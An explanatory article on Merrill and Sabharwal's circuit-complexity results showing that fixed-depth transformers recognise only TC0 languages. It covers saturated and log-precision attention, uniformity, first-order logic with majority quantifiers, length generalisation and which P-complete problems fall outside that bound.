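# Merrill and Sabharwal on what transformers can compute: circuit complexity, uniformity and logic

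## What does it mean to ask what a transformer can compute?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Since 2021 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have studied transformers the way theorists study other computers, by defining an idealised version and proving which problems it can solve and which it cannot solve with any choice of weights. Their central result is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in a single pass, can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC0.

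Sabharwal works at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. He took his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2005 and, according to AI2's page on Sabharwal, then spent five years at Cornell and more than three at IBM Watson. Merrill was starting a doctorate at New York University when the collaboration began. He has since joined the faculty of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago as an assistant professor, and TTIC's page on Merrill adds that he still does research part-time for Ai2. Their main joint papers, some of which reached a journal or conference a year later, are these:

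- 2021: *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, with Noah Smith, on transformers with a simplified form of attention.
- 2022: *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, which has the central bound, for transformers with limited numerical precision.
- 2023: *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, which restates the bound in logic, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, on models that write intermediate text before they answer.
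- 2024: *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, with Jackson Petty, on a rival architecture.
- 2025: *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, on models whose number of layers grows slowly with the input, and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, on blank tokens appended to the input.
- 2026: four papers with larger teams. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues' *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* and Merrill, Li and colleagues' *Olmo Hybrid* deal with recurrent and mixed architectures, Svete, Merrill and colleagues' *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* with padding again, and Li, Svete and colleagues' *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* with how many intermediate tokens an ordinary algorithm needs.

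### Language recognition

Merrill and Sabharwal define solving a problem as recognising a formal language, which is the standard definition in the theory of computation. A formal language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with more 1s than 0s. A machine recognises the language if it answers yes to every string in the set and no to every other string, at every length. In Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith's version for transformers, the network processes the whole string, a linear function turns the last layer's vector at the first position into a single number, and a positive number means yes.

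Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their bound for yes-or-no questions also applies directly to choices among finitely many options, and predicting the next word is such a choice. The bound does not apply to a model that reads back its own output before answering (chain of thought), which is in effect a different and stronger machine.

The words "at every length" matter because if strings had a maximum length, every language would be finite, and distinctions between easy and hard languages would mostly vanish, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* Real models do have a maximum input length, but according to the survey, it keeps growing, and some of the theoretical limits show up on quite short strings. For example, theory gives reasons to doubt that a transformer can tell whether a string contains an odd number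 of 1s, and Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers failed to learn this for strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

Depth, by contrast, does not change with the length of the input. A developer chooses the number of layers before training, and the same layers with the same weights then process a ten-word question and a hundred-page contract. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare this with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that can read strings of any length. A longer input means more work for a transformer, because each layer acts at more positions, but the layer does this extra work in parallel, so the number of stages that must follow one another is still the number of layers.

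These questions are about expressivity, meaning whether any setting of the weights solves the problem. If a proof shows that none does, then no trained model can solve it either, under the proof's assumptions. But training may fail to find a working setting even when one is proven to exist.

### Inside one layer

A transformer takes n tokens as input. An embedding turns token i and its position into a vector xᵢ. Each layer then replaces the n vectors with n new ones in two stages.

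Attention comes first, and it is the only place where information moves between positions. Three learned matrices turn each xᵢ into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of position j, as judged from position i, is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length m:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √m

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

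αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

The result for position i is the average of all the values under those weights:

bᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

In the second stage, a small feed-forward network f computes the new vector from xᵢ and bᵢ. This function is the same at every position and has no access to any other position. A layer usually contains several attention heads, each with its own three matrices, and f receives all their results. In models that generate text, position i may attend only to itself and earlier positions.

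If all the scores are equal, every weight is 1/n and the head computes a plain average. For example, if the value is 1 wherever the token is 1 and 0 elsewhere, the average is the share of 1s in the string, and f only has to compare it with one half. At the other extreme, if one score is far above the rest, nearly all the weight goes to that position and the head in effect copies its value. Much of the theory depends on whether an idealised transformer is allowed to average or only to copy.

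### Circuits and complexity classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. It takes bits as input, each gate computes a simple function of the bits it receives, and one gate gives the output. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. With enough processors, all gates at the same depth could work simultaneously, so depth measures the time an ideal parallel computer would need.

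A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognising a language requires a circuit family, with a separate circuit for each input length n. The question is then how their size and depth grow with n.

Circuits can recognise the language of binary strings that contain the pair 11. For length 5, four AND gates check the four neighbouring pairs, and one OR gate combines their outputs. For length n, the circuit needs n − 1 AND gates and one OR gate. It gets wider as n grows, but its depth stays at two, provided that the OR gate can take any number of inputs. Languages with circuits like this make up the class AC0.

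Majority is the problem of deciding whether more than half of the input bits are 1, and parity is the problem of deciding whether the number of 1s is odd. Neither is in AC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved this kind of limit in 1984 with a method called random restriction, which fixes most of the input bits at random. This tends to make a shallow circuit of ANDs and ORs much simpler, because a single 0 makes an AND output 0 and a single 1 makes an OR output 1. But parity still depends on every remaining bit.

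Threshold gates remedy this by counting. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1 (or, in a second version, at most k). One such gate decides majority, and a circuit of depth three decides parity for strings of any length n. For each odd number k up to n, two threshold gates and an AND check whether the string has exactly k 1s, and an OR combines the results. This construction also shows why majority cannot be in AC0, given that parity is not. A majority circuit with some of its inputs fixed can act as any threshold gate, so small constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates for majority would yield such circuits for parity.

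| Class | Languages recognisable with |
|---|---|
| AC0 | circuits of polynomial size and constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs for AND and OR |
| TC0 | the same, with threshold gates added |
| NC1 | circuits of polynomial size and depth O(log n); gates with at most two inputs |
| L | a Turing machine with O(log n) bits of working memory |
| P | a Turing machine that runs in polynomial time |

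A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. L and P are thus classes for ordinary step-by-step algorithms, and comparing them with circuit classes makes sense only when the circuits are uniform, meaning that one simple procedure can build the circuit for every length. For the uniform versions,

AC0 ⊂ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P.

The inclusions have short explanations. A logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can add n bits and so replace a threshold gate, which puts TC0 inside NC1. A machine can evaluate a circuit of logarithmic depth while storing only its current path through the gates, which takes O(log n) bits. A machine with so little memory has only polynomially many configurations, so it either stops within polynomial time or loops forever.

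Only the first inclusion is known to be strict. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1 and much smaller than P, but nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note in their August 2026 survey.

### Why circuits and not grammars

Before transformers, language processing relied heavily on recurrent neural networks, which read a string one token at a time and update an internal state at each step. An automaton works in much the same way, so theorists described recurrent networks by the automata they could simulate, including counter machines, which have a few integer-valued registers. It was natural to measure the networks' power against the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the grammar or automaton they require. Regular languages are at the bottom, context-free languages are above them, and at the top are all the languages a Turing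 machine can recognise.

A transformer carries no state from token to token, and its abilities do not match this ranking. Parity is a regular language, which a two-state automaton recognises by switching state at each 1, but it lies outside AC0. The language of strings of round and square brackets in which each type balances on its own, so that [(()]) is allowed, is not even context-free. But a threshold circuit can recognise it in constant depth by counting opening and closing brackets up to each position, and Strobl and colleagues list a transformer construction for it from 2020.

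Circuits are a closer fit because they have the same structure as a transformer. Both have a fixed depth and grow only in width as the input gets longer, and attention over n positions corresponds to gates with many inputs.

### The gap between the early results

In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that for any computation a Turing machine can carry out, there is a transformer that can carry it out too. Their proof assumed numbers of unlimited precision, which is a strong assumption because a single such number can encode an entire input string. It also allowed the model to generate any number of intermediate tokens before giving its answer. The second assumption may matter more. Strobl and colleagues report that a corollary of the construction simulates a Turing machine for T(n) steps with only O(log T(n)) bits of precision, but still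 uses a number of intermediate tokens proportional to T(n).

Other researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Michael Hahn (2020) analysed transformers with hard attention, in which each head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, or the leftmost one in a tie. He used a variant of random restriction to prove that they cannot recognise parity or correctly nested brackets of one type. For ordinary softmax attention, he proved a weaker result, which limits how closely a model's next-token probabilities can match the true ones as strings get longer.

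Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) then showed that every language a hard-attention transformer recognises is in AC0. Each head copies from only one position, so after one layer with H heads, a position holds information from at most H + 1 positions of the input, and after L layers from at most (H + 1)^L. With H and L fixed, that is a constant number of tokens and their positions, which O(log n) bits can describe. Any function of O(log n) bits has a truth table with polynomially many rows, so a constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it.

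By 2022, transformers had been proved to be universal computers under one set of assumptions and unable to take a majority vote under another. The first set allowed unlimited precision and unlimited time to write, while the second required an immediate answer from attention heads that could not average. Neither describes transformers in use well. Real hardware stores numbers in 16 or 32 bits, and real attention heads can spread their weight across positions. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith cite experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which transformers solved counting tasks by attending evenly to many positions, which hard attention forbids. A more faithful model would need heads that can average over tied positions (saturated attention) and numbers whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length (log precision).

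## Why does a fixed-depth transformer stay inside TC0?

The first proof that placed transformers inside TC0 covered a simplified form of attention. In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith studied saturated attention, in which a head gives weight 1/|M| to each position in M, the set of positions with the highest score, and 0 to every other position.

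Hard attention would give all the weight to the leftmost position in M, while softmax always leaves a little weight on every position. With scores of 3, 1, 3 and 0 at four positions, the weights are:

| Attention | Weights |
|---|---|
| Hard | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Saturated | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 |
| Softmax | 0.46, 0.06, 0.46, 0.02 |

Softmax approaches saturated attention as the scores grow. If all four scores are ten times larger, the second position's weight drops from 0.06 to about one billionth, and the first and third positions each get almost half of the weight.

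Training seems to push transformers toward saturation, because it makes their weights grow. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 checkpoints of the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model. The overall size of the weights grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while their direction stabilized. They also proved that if all weights keep growing at the same rate, a network approaches its saturated version.

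To measure how close trained models were to saturation, the team multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the vectors before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In the last layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet but only 0.65 for RoBERTa. It reached 1.00 for small models the team trained itself, and most of their attention heads either picked out about one position or averaged over all available positions. Saturation therefore describes the small models very well but the larger models of 2020 only roughly. The team also expected weight growth to depend heavily on the learning-rate schedule, so it may differ in other models.

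### Majority with a single head

One saturated head is enough to decide majority. The embedding turns each 0 into the vector (1, 0) and each 1 into (0, 1). If the query and key matrices contain only zeros, all the scores are equal, so for the string 1101 the head gives each of the four positions a weight of 1/4. The average is then (1/4, 3/4), which is the share of 0s followed by the share of 1s. The feed-forward network only has to check whether the second number is larger, and here it outputs yes. For 1001 the average is (1/2, 1/2), and the output is no.

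The same weights work for strings of every length, so this transformer recognises majority. Hard-attention transformers can recognise only languages in AC0, and majority lies outside AC0, so averaging lets a transformer recognise a language that they cannot.

The construction also works in the standard architecture. A linear map can turn the average into a pair of numbers, the share of 1s minus the share of 0s, followed by 0. For 1101 this is (1/2, 0). Layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real transformers, preserves the order of the two numbers, and a linear function can then determine which is larger. Softmax would work equally well because it also gives equal weights to equal scores.

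### How a number format can make one layer all-powerful

Averaging has a less welcome consequence if the numbers can be arbitrary fractions. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith show this with prime numbers. Let pᵢ be the i-th prime. The embedding gives position i the value 1/pᵢ if its token is 1, and the value 0 if its token is 0. One head then adds up the values (leaving aside the division by n). For 1101 the sum is

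1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 = 41/42.

The denominator is 42 = 2 × 3 × 7, the product of the first, second and fourth primes, so the 1s must be at positions 1, 2 and 4. A single number encodes the entire string, and the function that follows the head can decide from it whether the string belongs to the language.

The theorem requires only that each function inside the transformer produce an output at most a constant factor longer than its input. A yes-or-no answer is one bit long, so any decision function meets this condition, computable or not. A transformer with one layer and one head can therefore recognise any language, including undecidable ones.

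Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith took this as a reason to restrict the number format, not as evidence about real transformers. They switched from rational numbers to floats, which they define as fractions whose denominator is a power of two. A sum of such fractions needs no common denominator larger than the largest one already present, so the sum of n floats with O(log n) bits each also has only O(log n) bits. When the denominators are different primes, the common denominator is their product, which for a string of 1,024 ones would take more than 11,000 bits. With floats, every value in a saturated transformer stays short, which allowed the researchers to prove that such transformers recognise only languages in TC0.

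### The proof for log precision

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal removed the restriction to saturated attention. The earlier argument did not extend to softmax, because the exponential of a number with few bits can have very many bits. They therefore assumed that values are short. In a log-precision transformer, the whole vector at each position has at most c log n bits, for some constant c, and each head rounds its sums to fit this limit.

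For n = 1,024 and c = 2, that is 20 bits. Naming one of 1,024 positions takes 10 bits, so such a vector can hold two positions or two counts, but not a copy of the input. The proof turns each part of the transformer into a small circuit and then connects these circuits.

Most parts of a transformer compute a function of a few short vectors, so a lookup table can replace each of them, as in Hao, Angluin and Frank's proof for hard attention. For an input of c log n bits, the table has 2^(c log n) = n^c rows. A circuit implements the table with one AND gate for each row and one OR gate for each output bit. Each AND gate recognises its row's input, and each OR gate combines the AND gates for the rows where its output bit should be 1. For example, to test whether two bits differ, one AND gate recognises 01, another recognises 10, and an OR gate combines them. Including the NOT gates at the start,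 the circuit has depth three, whatever the function.

The attention head's sum is the exception, because it adds vectors from all n positions. With 1,024 positions and 20 bits each, it has 20,480 input bits, and a lookup table would need 2^20,480 rows. Computing the sum in constant depth and polynomial size requires threshold gates. Circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates can't do it within those limits, because adding n single bits is enough to compute their majority, which such circuits can't compute.

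Merrill and Sabharwal write each short float as m · 2^e, with half of the bits for m and half for e. They multiply all the numbers by the same power of two to make them integers. The exponent has only O(log n) bits, so its value is at most polynomial in n, and each integer has at most polynomially many digits. Adding n integers of that length is a classical problem in TC0. Threshold gates count the 1s in each binary column in constant depth, and further gates handle the carries. The circuit then keeps only the leading digits, so the result is short again. With 20-bit numbers, this rounding changes the value by at most one part in 256.

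The depth of the complete circuit follows by addition. If s is the depth of the summation circuit, one transformer layer needs

- 3 levels of gates for the attention scores,
- s levels to add up the scores, which gives the number to divide by,
- 3 levels to multiply each vector by its weight,
- s levels to add up the weighted vectors,
- 3 levels for the feed-forward network.

That is 9 + 2s per layer. The embedding is one more lookup table of depth 3, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

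3 + (9 + 2s)d.

Each layer computes all its positions and heads in parallel, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper. If s were 10, a 32-layer transformer would become a circuit of depth 931, whether the input had ten tokens or a million.

The circuit's size is polynomial in n, but it can still be far too large to build. The proof only requires that the circuit exist. For n = 1,024 and c = 2, a table that takes one vector as input has about a million rows. A score depends on two vectors, so its table has 2^40 rows, or about 10^12. The weighting step takes a score, the sum of the scores and a vector, so its table has 2^60 rows, or about 10^18. Each head needs such a table for each of about a million pairs of positions, which takes about 10^24 gates, or n^8. These figures assume vectors of only 20 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each would have 65,536 bits, and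 its table would have 2^65,536 rows.

The proof assumes only that each function reads a few short vectors. It doesn't use the softmax formula or the structure of the feed-forward network, so it covers every attention function. If the functions also need little memory, one simple procedure can build the circuits for all input lengths, which gives the uniform version of the bound.

### What happens at other precisions

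The argument so far assumes numbers of O(log n) bits, but real hardware uses formats whose length does not grow with n. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that with a constant number of bits, and with rounding after every addition, transformers recognise only languages in AC0. They treat a running sum as an automaton whose states are the finitely many numbers that the format can represent. Rounded addition never reverses the order of two numbers, so repeating the same additions can push the total up or down until it stops changing, but cannot make it alternate between two states, as an automaton for parity must. Automata without such cycles recognise only languages in AC0.

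Taken literally, then, a real transformer is even weaker on long enough inputs than the TC0 bound suggests. Kolaitis and Sengupta nevertheless consider constant precision a less informative model, partly because such a transformer cannot attend evenly to ever longer strings. Log precision avoids this problem and needs few bits, since 20 are enough to number a million positions.

Li and colleagues also raise an objection to the log-precision proof. Merrill and Sabharwal add up all the numbers exactly and round once at the end, whereas computers usually round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 + 4 remains 1000 if the 4s are added one at a time, but becomes 1010 if they are added together first. Li and colleagues proved that log-precision transformers with fixed-point numbers stay in TC0 under this kind of rounding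 too. They left the question open for floating-point numbers.

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (the title refers to a strict form of uniformity), proved that the bound also holds for longer numbers, whose bit length can grow as any polynomial in n. Lookup tables would then be exponentially large, so he replaces them with circuits for the arithmetic that a transformer performs. Multiplication and division of integers this long are in TC0, and a sufficiently long Taylor series approximates exponentials and square roots.

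For averaging attention, Chiang needs no rounding if the weights are rational and there is no layer normalisation. The exact fractions get longer by a factor of about n per layer. After L layers they have on the order of n^L times as many bits as the position embeddings, which is still polynomial in n because L is fixed.

This result is compatible with the prime-number construction, which also combines averaging attention with exact fractions. That construction lets an arbitrary function decode the attention head's sum, while Chiang's transformers use an ordinary feed-forward network, which performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons. Even if the head encodes the whole string in one number, the network can extract little from it in so few steps.

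| Numbers | Attention and internal functions | Languages recognised | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant number of bits | softmax, rounding after each addition | only languages in AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| O(log n) bits | any attention, any functions of short vectors | only languages in TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| polynomially many bits | softmax, standard layers | only languages in TC0 | Chiang |
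| exact fractions | averaging, standard layers without layer normalisation | only languages in TC0 | Chiang |
| exact fractions | averaging, almost unrestricted functions | all languages | Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith |

The table omits exact softmax over the real numbers. Chiang's result also covers this case if the final score always differs from zero by at least 2^(-p(n)) for some polynomial p. To leave TC0, a softmax transformer would have to base its answers on even smaller differences, which no physical computer could detect. Chiang says the precisions in his theorems go far beyond anything practical, but the theorems are useful because they rule out using such precision to get around the bound.

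### Does a transformer use all of TC0?

The proofs so far give an upper limit, and a transformer might fall well short of it. Li and colleagues found that the gap depends on width, the number of entries in the vector at each position. Their results allow separate weights for each input length n. If the width can grow polynomially with n, transformers with log precision recognise exactly the languages in TC0, and those with constant precision recognise exactly the languages in AC0. If the width grows only logarithmically, they are strictly weaker at either precision. Real models have a fixed width, so TC0 probably overestimates what they can do in one pass.

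Svete and colleagues give an intuitive reason. Attention compares pairs of positions, so one layer does roughly n² parallel work, whereas a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates or more. Adding blank padding tokens lets the transformer do more parallel work, and with enough padding its width no longer matters.

A transformer of fixed width can come closer to the limit if the input contains instructions. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with 2d layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d, given a description of the circuit followed by its input bits. Each level of gates takes two layers. In the first, the tokens representing a gate's inputs retrieve their values. In the second, attention averages those values, as in the majority construction, and the gate compares the share of 1s with its threshold.

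### What training finds

All these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith also tested whether training finds them for majority. They trained one-layer transformers on strings with an average length of 50 and tested them on longer strings, with average lengths up to 250. One version had no information about positions, another learned a vector for each position, and the third used the fixed sine and cosine patterns of the original transformer design.

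The version without position information generalized best to longer strings, followed by the one with learned position vectors. The version with sine and cosine patterns did worst, even though the architecture can compute majority. The one-head solution ignores positions, so position information is useless for this task, and adding it apparently led training towards solutions that worked only near the training lengths.

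Parity shows a much wider gap between what a transformer can express and what it learns. Averaging attention, unlike hard attention, can recognise parity, given suitable position encodings. Yet trained transformers have repeatedly failed in experiments to generalise parity to strings longer than those seen in training. TC0 is therefore a poor guide to what transformers learn, and several researchers have looked for a smaller class that predicts it better.

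The leading candidate is C-RASP, a small formal language for conditions based on counting. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts, so it can express majority in one line, but it cannot express parity. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learning procedure generalises to longer strings on the languages that C-RASP can define. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) supports this with experiments on regular languages, in which transformers reliably handled longer strings for languages inside C-RASP and consistently failed for those outside, whatever the random seed.

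One exception is bounded parity, the task of checking whether a string with at most k copies of the letter a contains an even number of them. C-RASP can do this by listing the cases, but transformers still fail to generalise on it, even for k = 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the amount of training data needed. Their upper bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with k for bounded parity, but only polynomially for a version of majority that also requires more than k copies of a. An upper bound cannot prove that bounded parity needs that many examples, but transformers did much better on the majority task in their experiments, which fits this explanation.

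Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that for C-RASP programs with only one level of counting, training strings of moderate length are enough to determine the right program. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, then proved that when counts can depend on other counts, no algorithm can calculate from the size of the program how long the training strings must be. The same holds for transformers with two or more layers if their precision may grow inside the attention heads. With fixed precision, a bound on this length exists, but in the worst case it is exponential in the size of the program.

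## Which problems does the bound rule out, and how firmly?

A fixed-depth transformer cannot solve a problem outside TC0. To find such problems, Merrill and Sabharwal compare TC0 with classes of ordinary algorithms such as L and P. This comparison works only if the circuits are uniform.

### Why the circuits must be uniform

If all Turing machines are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the strings of n 1s for which machine n eventually halts form a language that no algorithm recognises, because recognising it would solve the halting problem. A very simple circuit family does recognise it. There is only one string of 1s of each length, so the circuit for length n just outputs a fixed bit, 1 if machine n halts and 0 if not. These circuits exist even though nobody can work out all the bits.

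Without uniformity, even AC0 contains an undecidable language, so neither AC0 nor TC0 is a subset of P. A proof that transformers are in non-uniform TC0 therefore doesn't show how they compare with ordinary algorithms. It also doesn't use the fact that a transformer has the same weights for every input length, so those weights cannot store a separate answer for each length.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that their circuit-evaluating transformer can recognise any language in non-uniform TC0 if its input includes a description of the right circuit for the length of the string being tested. This includes the halting language, but writing the circuit descriptions for that language would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

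### Printing the circuit with little memory

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* therefore proves a uniform version of the bound. A single Turing machine receives the number n and prints the circuit for inputs of length n, using only O(log n) bits of working memory. The output does not count as memory, so the machine can print polynomially many gates as long as it never rereads them.

To build the lookup table for a function of one 20-bit vector, as in the earlier example with n = 1,024, the machine first prints the 20 inputs and their negations. It then runs a 20-bit counter through the rows of the table and prints the AND gate for each row. For each output bit, it restarts the counter and computes the function for every row to determine which AND gates to connect to that bit's OR gate. It only has to store the counter, the index of the output bit and some scratch work for the function.

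Because of the scratch work, the uniform proof assumes that the functions inside the transformer need only O(log n) bits of memory, which the non-uniform proof did not require. Feed-forward networks that operate on short numbers meet this condition.

The machine must also connect the tables to one another without storing their positions. It pads tables of the same kind with unused gates so that they all have the same size z. If these tables follow one another from gate 1, the output of table j is gate jz, which the machine finds by multiplication.

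### From logarithmic memory to logarithmic time

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022; conference version 2023) tightened the requirement from logarithmic memory to logarithmic time. A machine cannot print a whole circuit in O(log n) steps. It has just enough time to read a gate's number and do a little arithmetic. The definition therefore requires one procedure that takes a gate's number and returns its type, and another that takes two gates and returns whether a wire connects them.

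Padding also helps here if each block's size in gates is a power of two. With blocks of 2^20 gates, the last 20 binary digits of a gate's number give its place within the block and the remaining digits identify the block, so the procedure can separate them without a slow division. Every position in a transformer has the same components in the same order, so a small fixed table is enough to determine what each block computes.

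The stricter result, proved later, covers a narrower class of networks. It assumes the standard formulas for softmax attention, layer normalisation and the feed-forward network, whereas *The Parallelism Tradeoff* allows any attention and feed-forward functions that need little memory to compute.

### A transformer as a sentence of logic

Log-time uniformity also connects transformers to logic. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing proved in 1990 that the languages in log-time-uniform TC0 are exactly those definable in FO(M), first-order logic with majority quantifiers. So for every log-precision transformer that answers yes or no, there is an FO(M) sentence that gives the same answer on every string of every length.

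Variables in FO(M) stand for positions in the string. The formula a(i) means that position i holds the letter a. Formulas can also compare and add positions, and read single binary digits of a position's number. There are three quantifiers:

- ∃i means "for some position i",
- ∀i means "for every position i",
- Mi means "for at least half of all positions i".

Consider the language of strings with equal numbers of a and b in which every a comes before every b. Merrill and Sabharwal define it with this sentence:

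(Mi. a(i)) ∧ (Mj. b(j)) ∧ ¬∃k, ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

The first two parts require at least half of the letters to be a and at least half to be b, so each makes up exactly half. The last part forbids any b that comes before an a.

| String | At least half a | At least half b | No b before an a | In the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaabbb | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| aabbbb | no | yes | yes | no |
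| abaabb | yes | yes | no | no |

Every log-precision transformer has an equivalent FO(M) sentence, but the theorem does not prove the converse. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many FO(M) sentences have no equivalent transformer, and they conjecture that sentences with at most two levels of nested quantifiers are enough for all transformers.

The bound also implies that one integer division can replace the whole network. For any transformer and input, there are two integers a and b, definable from the input in first-order logic, such that the transformer's answer is a particular binary digit of a/b rounded down. This holds because division is one of the hardest problems in FO(M), so every other problem in the class reduces to it.

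### A weaker logic for fixed precision

*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) gives a smaller logic for transformers that store each number in a constant number of bits. This logic, FOC[+;MOD], can count the positions that satisfy a condition and compare sums of such counts. It can also test the remainder when a position's number is divided by a fixed m, such as whether the position is odd. But it cannot express that one position comes before another.

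Every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent sentence in this logic, if the attention heads compute their averages exactly and round afterwards. Transformers with unlimited precision can recognise every language the logic defines.

FOC[+;MOD] can express that a string has equally many a's and b's, but not that all the a's come first. A sentence that tests only whether positions are odd or even gives the same answer for aabb and baab, because they differ only by a swap of the letters at positions 1 and 3, which are both odd. For a sentence with several divisors, let N be their product and take the string of N a's followed by N b's. Swapping the letters at positions 1 and N + 1 breaks the order but doesn't change the sentence's answer. So no fixed-precision transformer of this kind recognises the language of strings made up of n a's followed by n b's.

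However, Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers in experiments learn an even harder language, whose strings consist of a's, then b's, then c's, in equal numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the mismatch to the assumption of fixed precision. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n positions, each weight is 1/n, which rounds to zero when n is large enough. By their formula, this happens beyond 2^11 = 2,048 tokens in an 8-bit format, beyond 2^26 (about 67 million) in the standard 16-bit format, and beyond 2^134 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a larger range. The fixed-precision limit therefore hardly matters for most formats at today's input lengths.

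Rounding also affects what a transformer can recognise. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) studied floating-point transformers that round after each addition and have no position information. These networks can only count each token up to some fixed limit. They can recognise whether a string has exactly five a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's, a property that FOC[+;MOD] can define.

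### What the sentence offers interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained network computes. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest writing these explanations in FO(M), because a person can check each part of an FO(M) sentence against the input, whereas a transformer layer maps one set of hard-to-read vectors to another. RASP, an earlier language for this purpose, has a compiler that turns programs into transformers. FO(M) suits translating transformers into sentences, because every log-precision transformer has an equivalent FO(M) sentence.

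The sentence that the theorem guarantees may be too long to read. In Chiang and colleagues' translation, each step lists all possible inputs and outputs of a function, so the sentence can grow exponentially with the number of bits. A function of two 16-bit numbers has 2^32 possible inputs, or about four billion. A sentence of that size would describe the network exactly, but somebody would still have to find a short one. Merrill and Sabharwal left the practical side of this to future work.

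### Problems that are out of reach if the classes differ

Merrill and Sabharwal use completeness to rule out specific problems. A problem is complete for P if it belongs to P and every problem in P can be translated into it by a very simple procedure. If a fixed-depth, log-precision transformer solved such a problem, a threshold circuit could do the translation and then simulate the transformer, so all of P would lie inside uniform TC0. Therefore, if uniform TC0 is smaller than P, no such transformer solves any P-complete problem.

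| Problem | Question | Out of reach if |
|---|---|---|
| Graph connectivity | Does a path connect two given nodes of an undirected graph? | uniform TC0 ≠ L |
| Horn satisfiability | Can all the given rules, such as "if x and y, then z", hold together? | uniform TC0 ≠ P |
| Linear equations | Does Ax = b have a solution with no negative entries? | uniform TC0 ≠ P |
| Universal context-free recognition | Does a given grammar generate a given string? | uniform TC0 ≠ P |
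| Propositional satisfiability | Can a given logical formula be true? | uniform TC0 ≠ NP |

Horn satisfiability shows why such problems look hard for a shallow network. The obvious method starts from the known facts and applies the rules until nothing new follows. In a chain of n rules, each rule may depend on the result of the one before, but the network has the same number of layers however long the chain is.

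Two of the problems are narrower than their names suggest. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the linear problem as finding x with Ax = b, but the P-complete version also requires that x have no negative entries. Without that condition, fast parallel algorithms exist. In the grammar problem, the grammar is part of the input and may contain rules that produce the empty string. The result therefore does not rule out a transformer built for one fixed grammar.

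The conditions also differ in strength. NP contains all problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, so it includes P. If TC0 equalled NP, P would also equal NP, which very few experts expect. The bound therefore rules out propositional satisfiability more firmly than Horn satisfiability, and Horn satisfiability more firmly than graph connectivity. Ruling out the composition of permutations, which is complete for the even smaller class NC1, requires the strongest assumption.

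Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers could help test such conjectures. If a trained transformer generalised perfectly to harder cases of a problem thought to be outside TC0, that would hint that the problem is actually in TC0. Failure would reveal little, since transformers also fail to generalise on parity, which is in TC0.

### What needs no conjecture

A few limits are certain. For example, no log-precision transformer can exactly solve the general planning problem, which is to decide whether some sequence of actions leads from a starting state to a goal. This problem is as hard as any that a machine can solve with polynomial memory. Log-precision transformers solve only problems in L, the class solvable with logarithmic memory, and machines with polynomial memory provably solve more.

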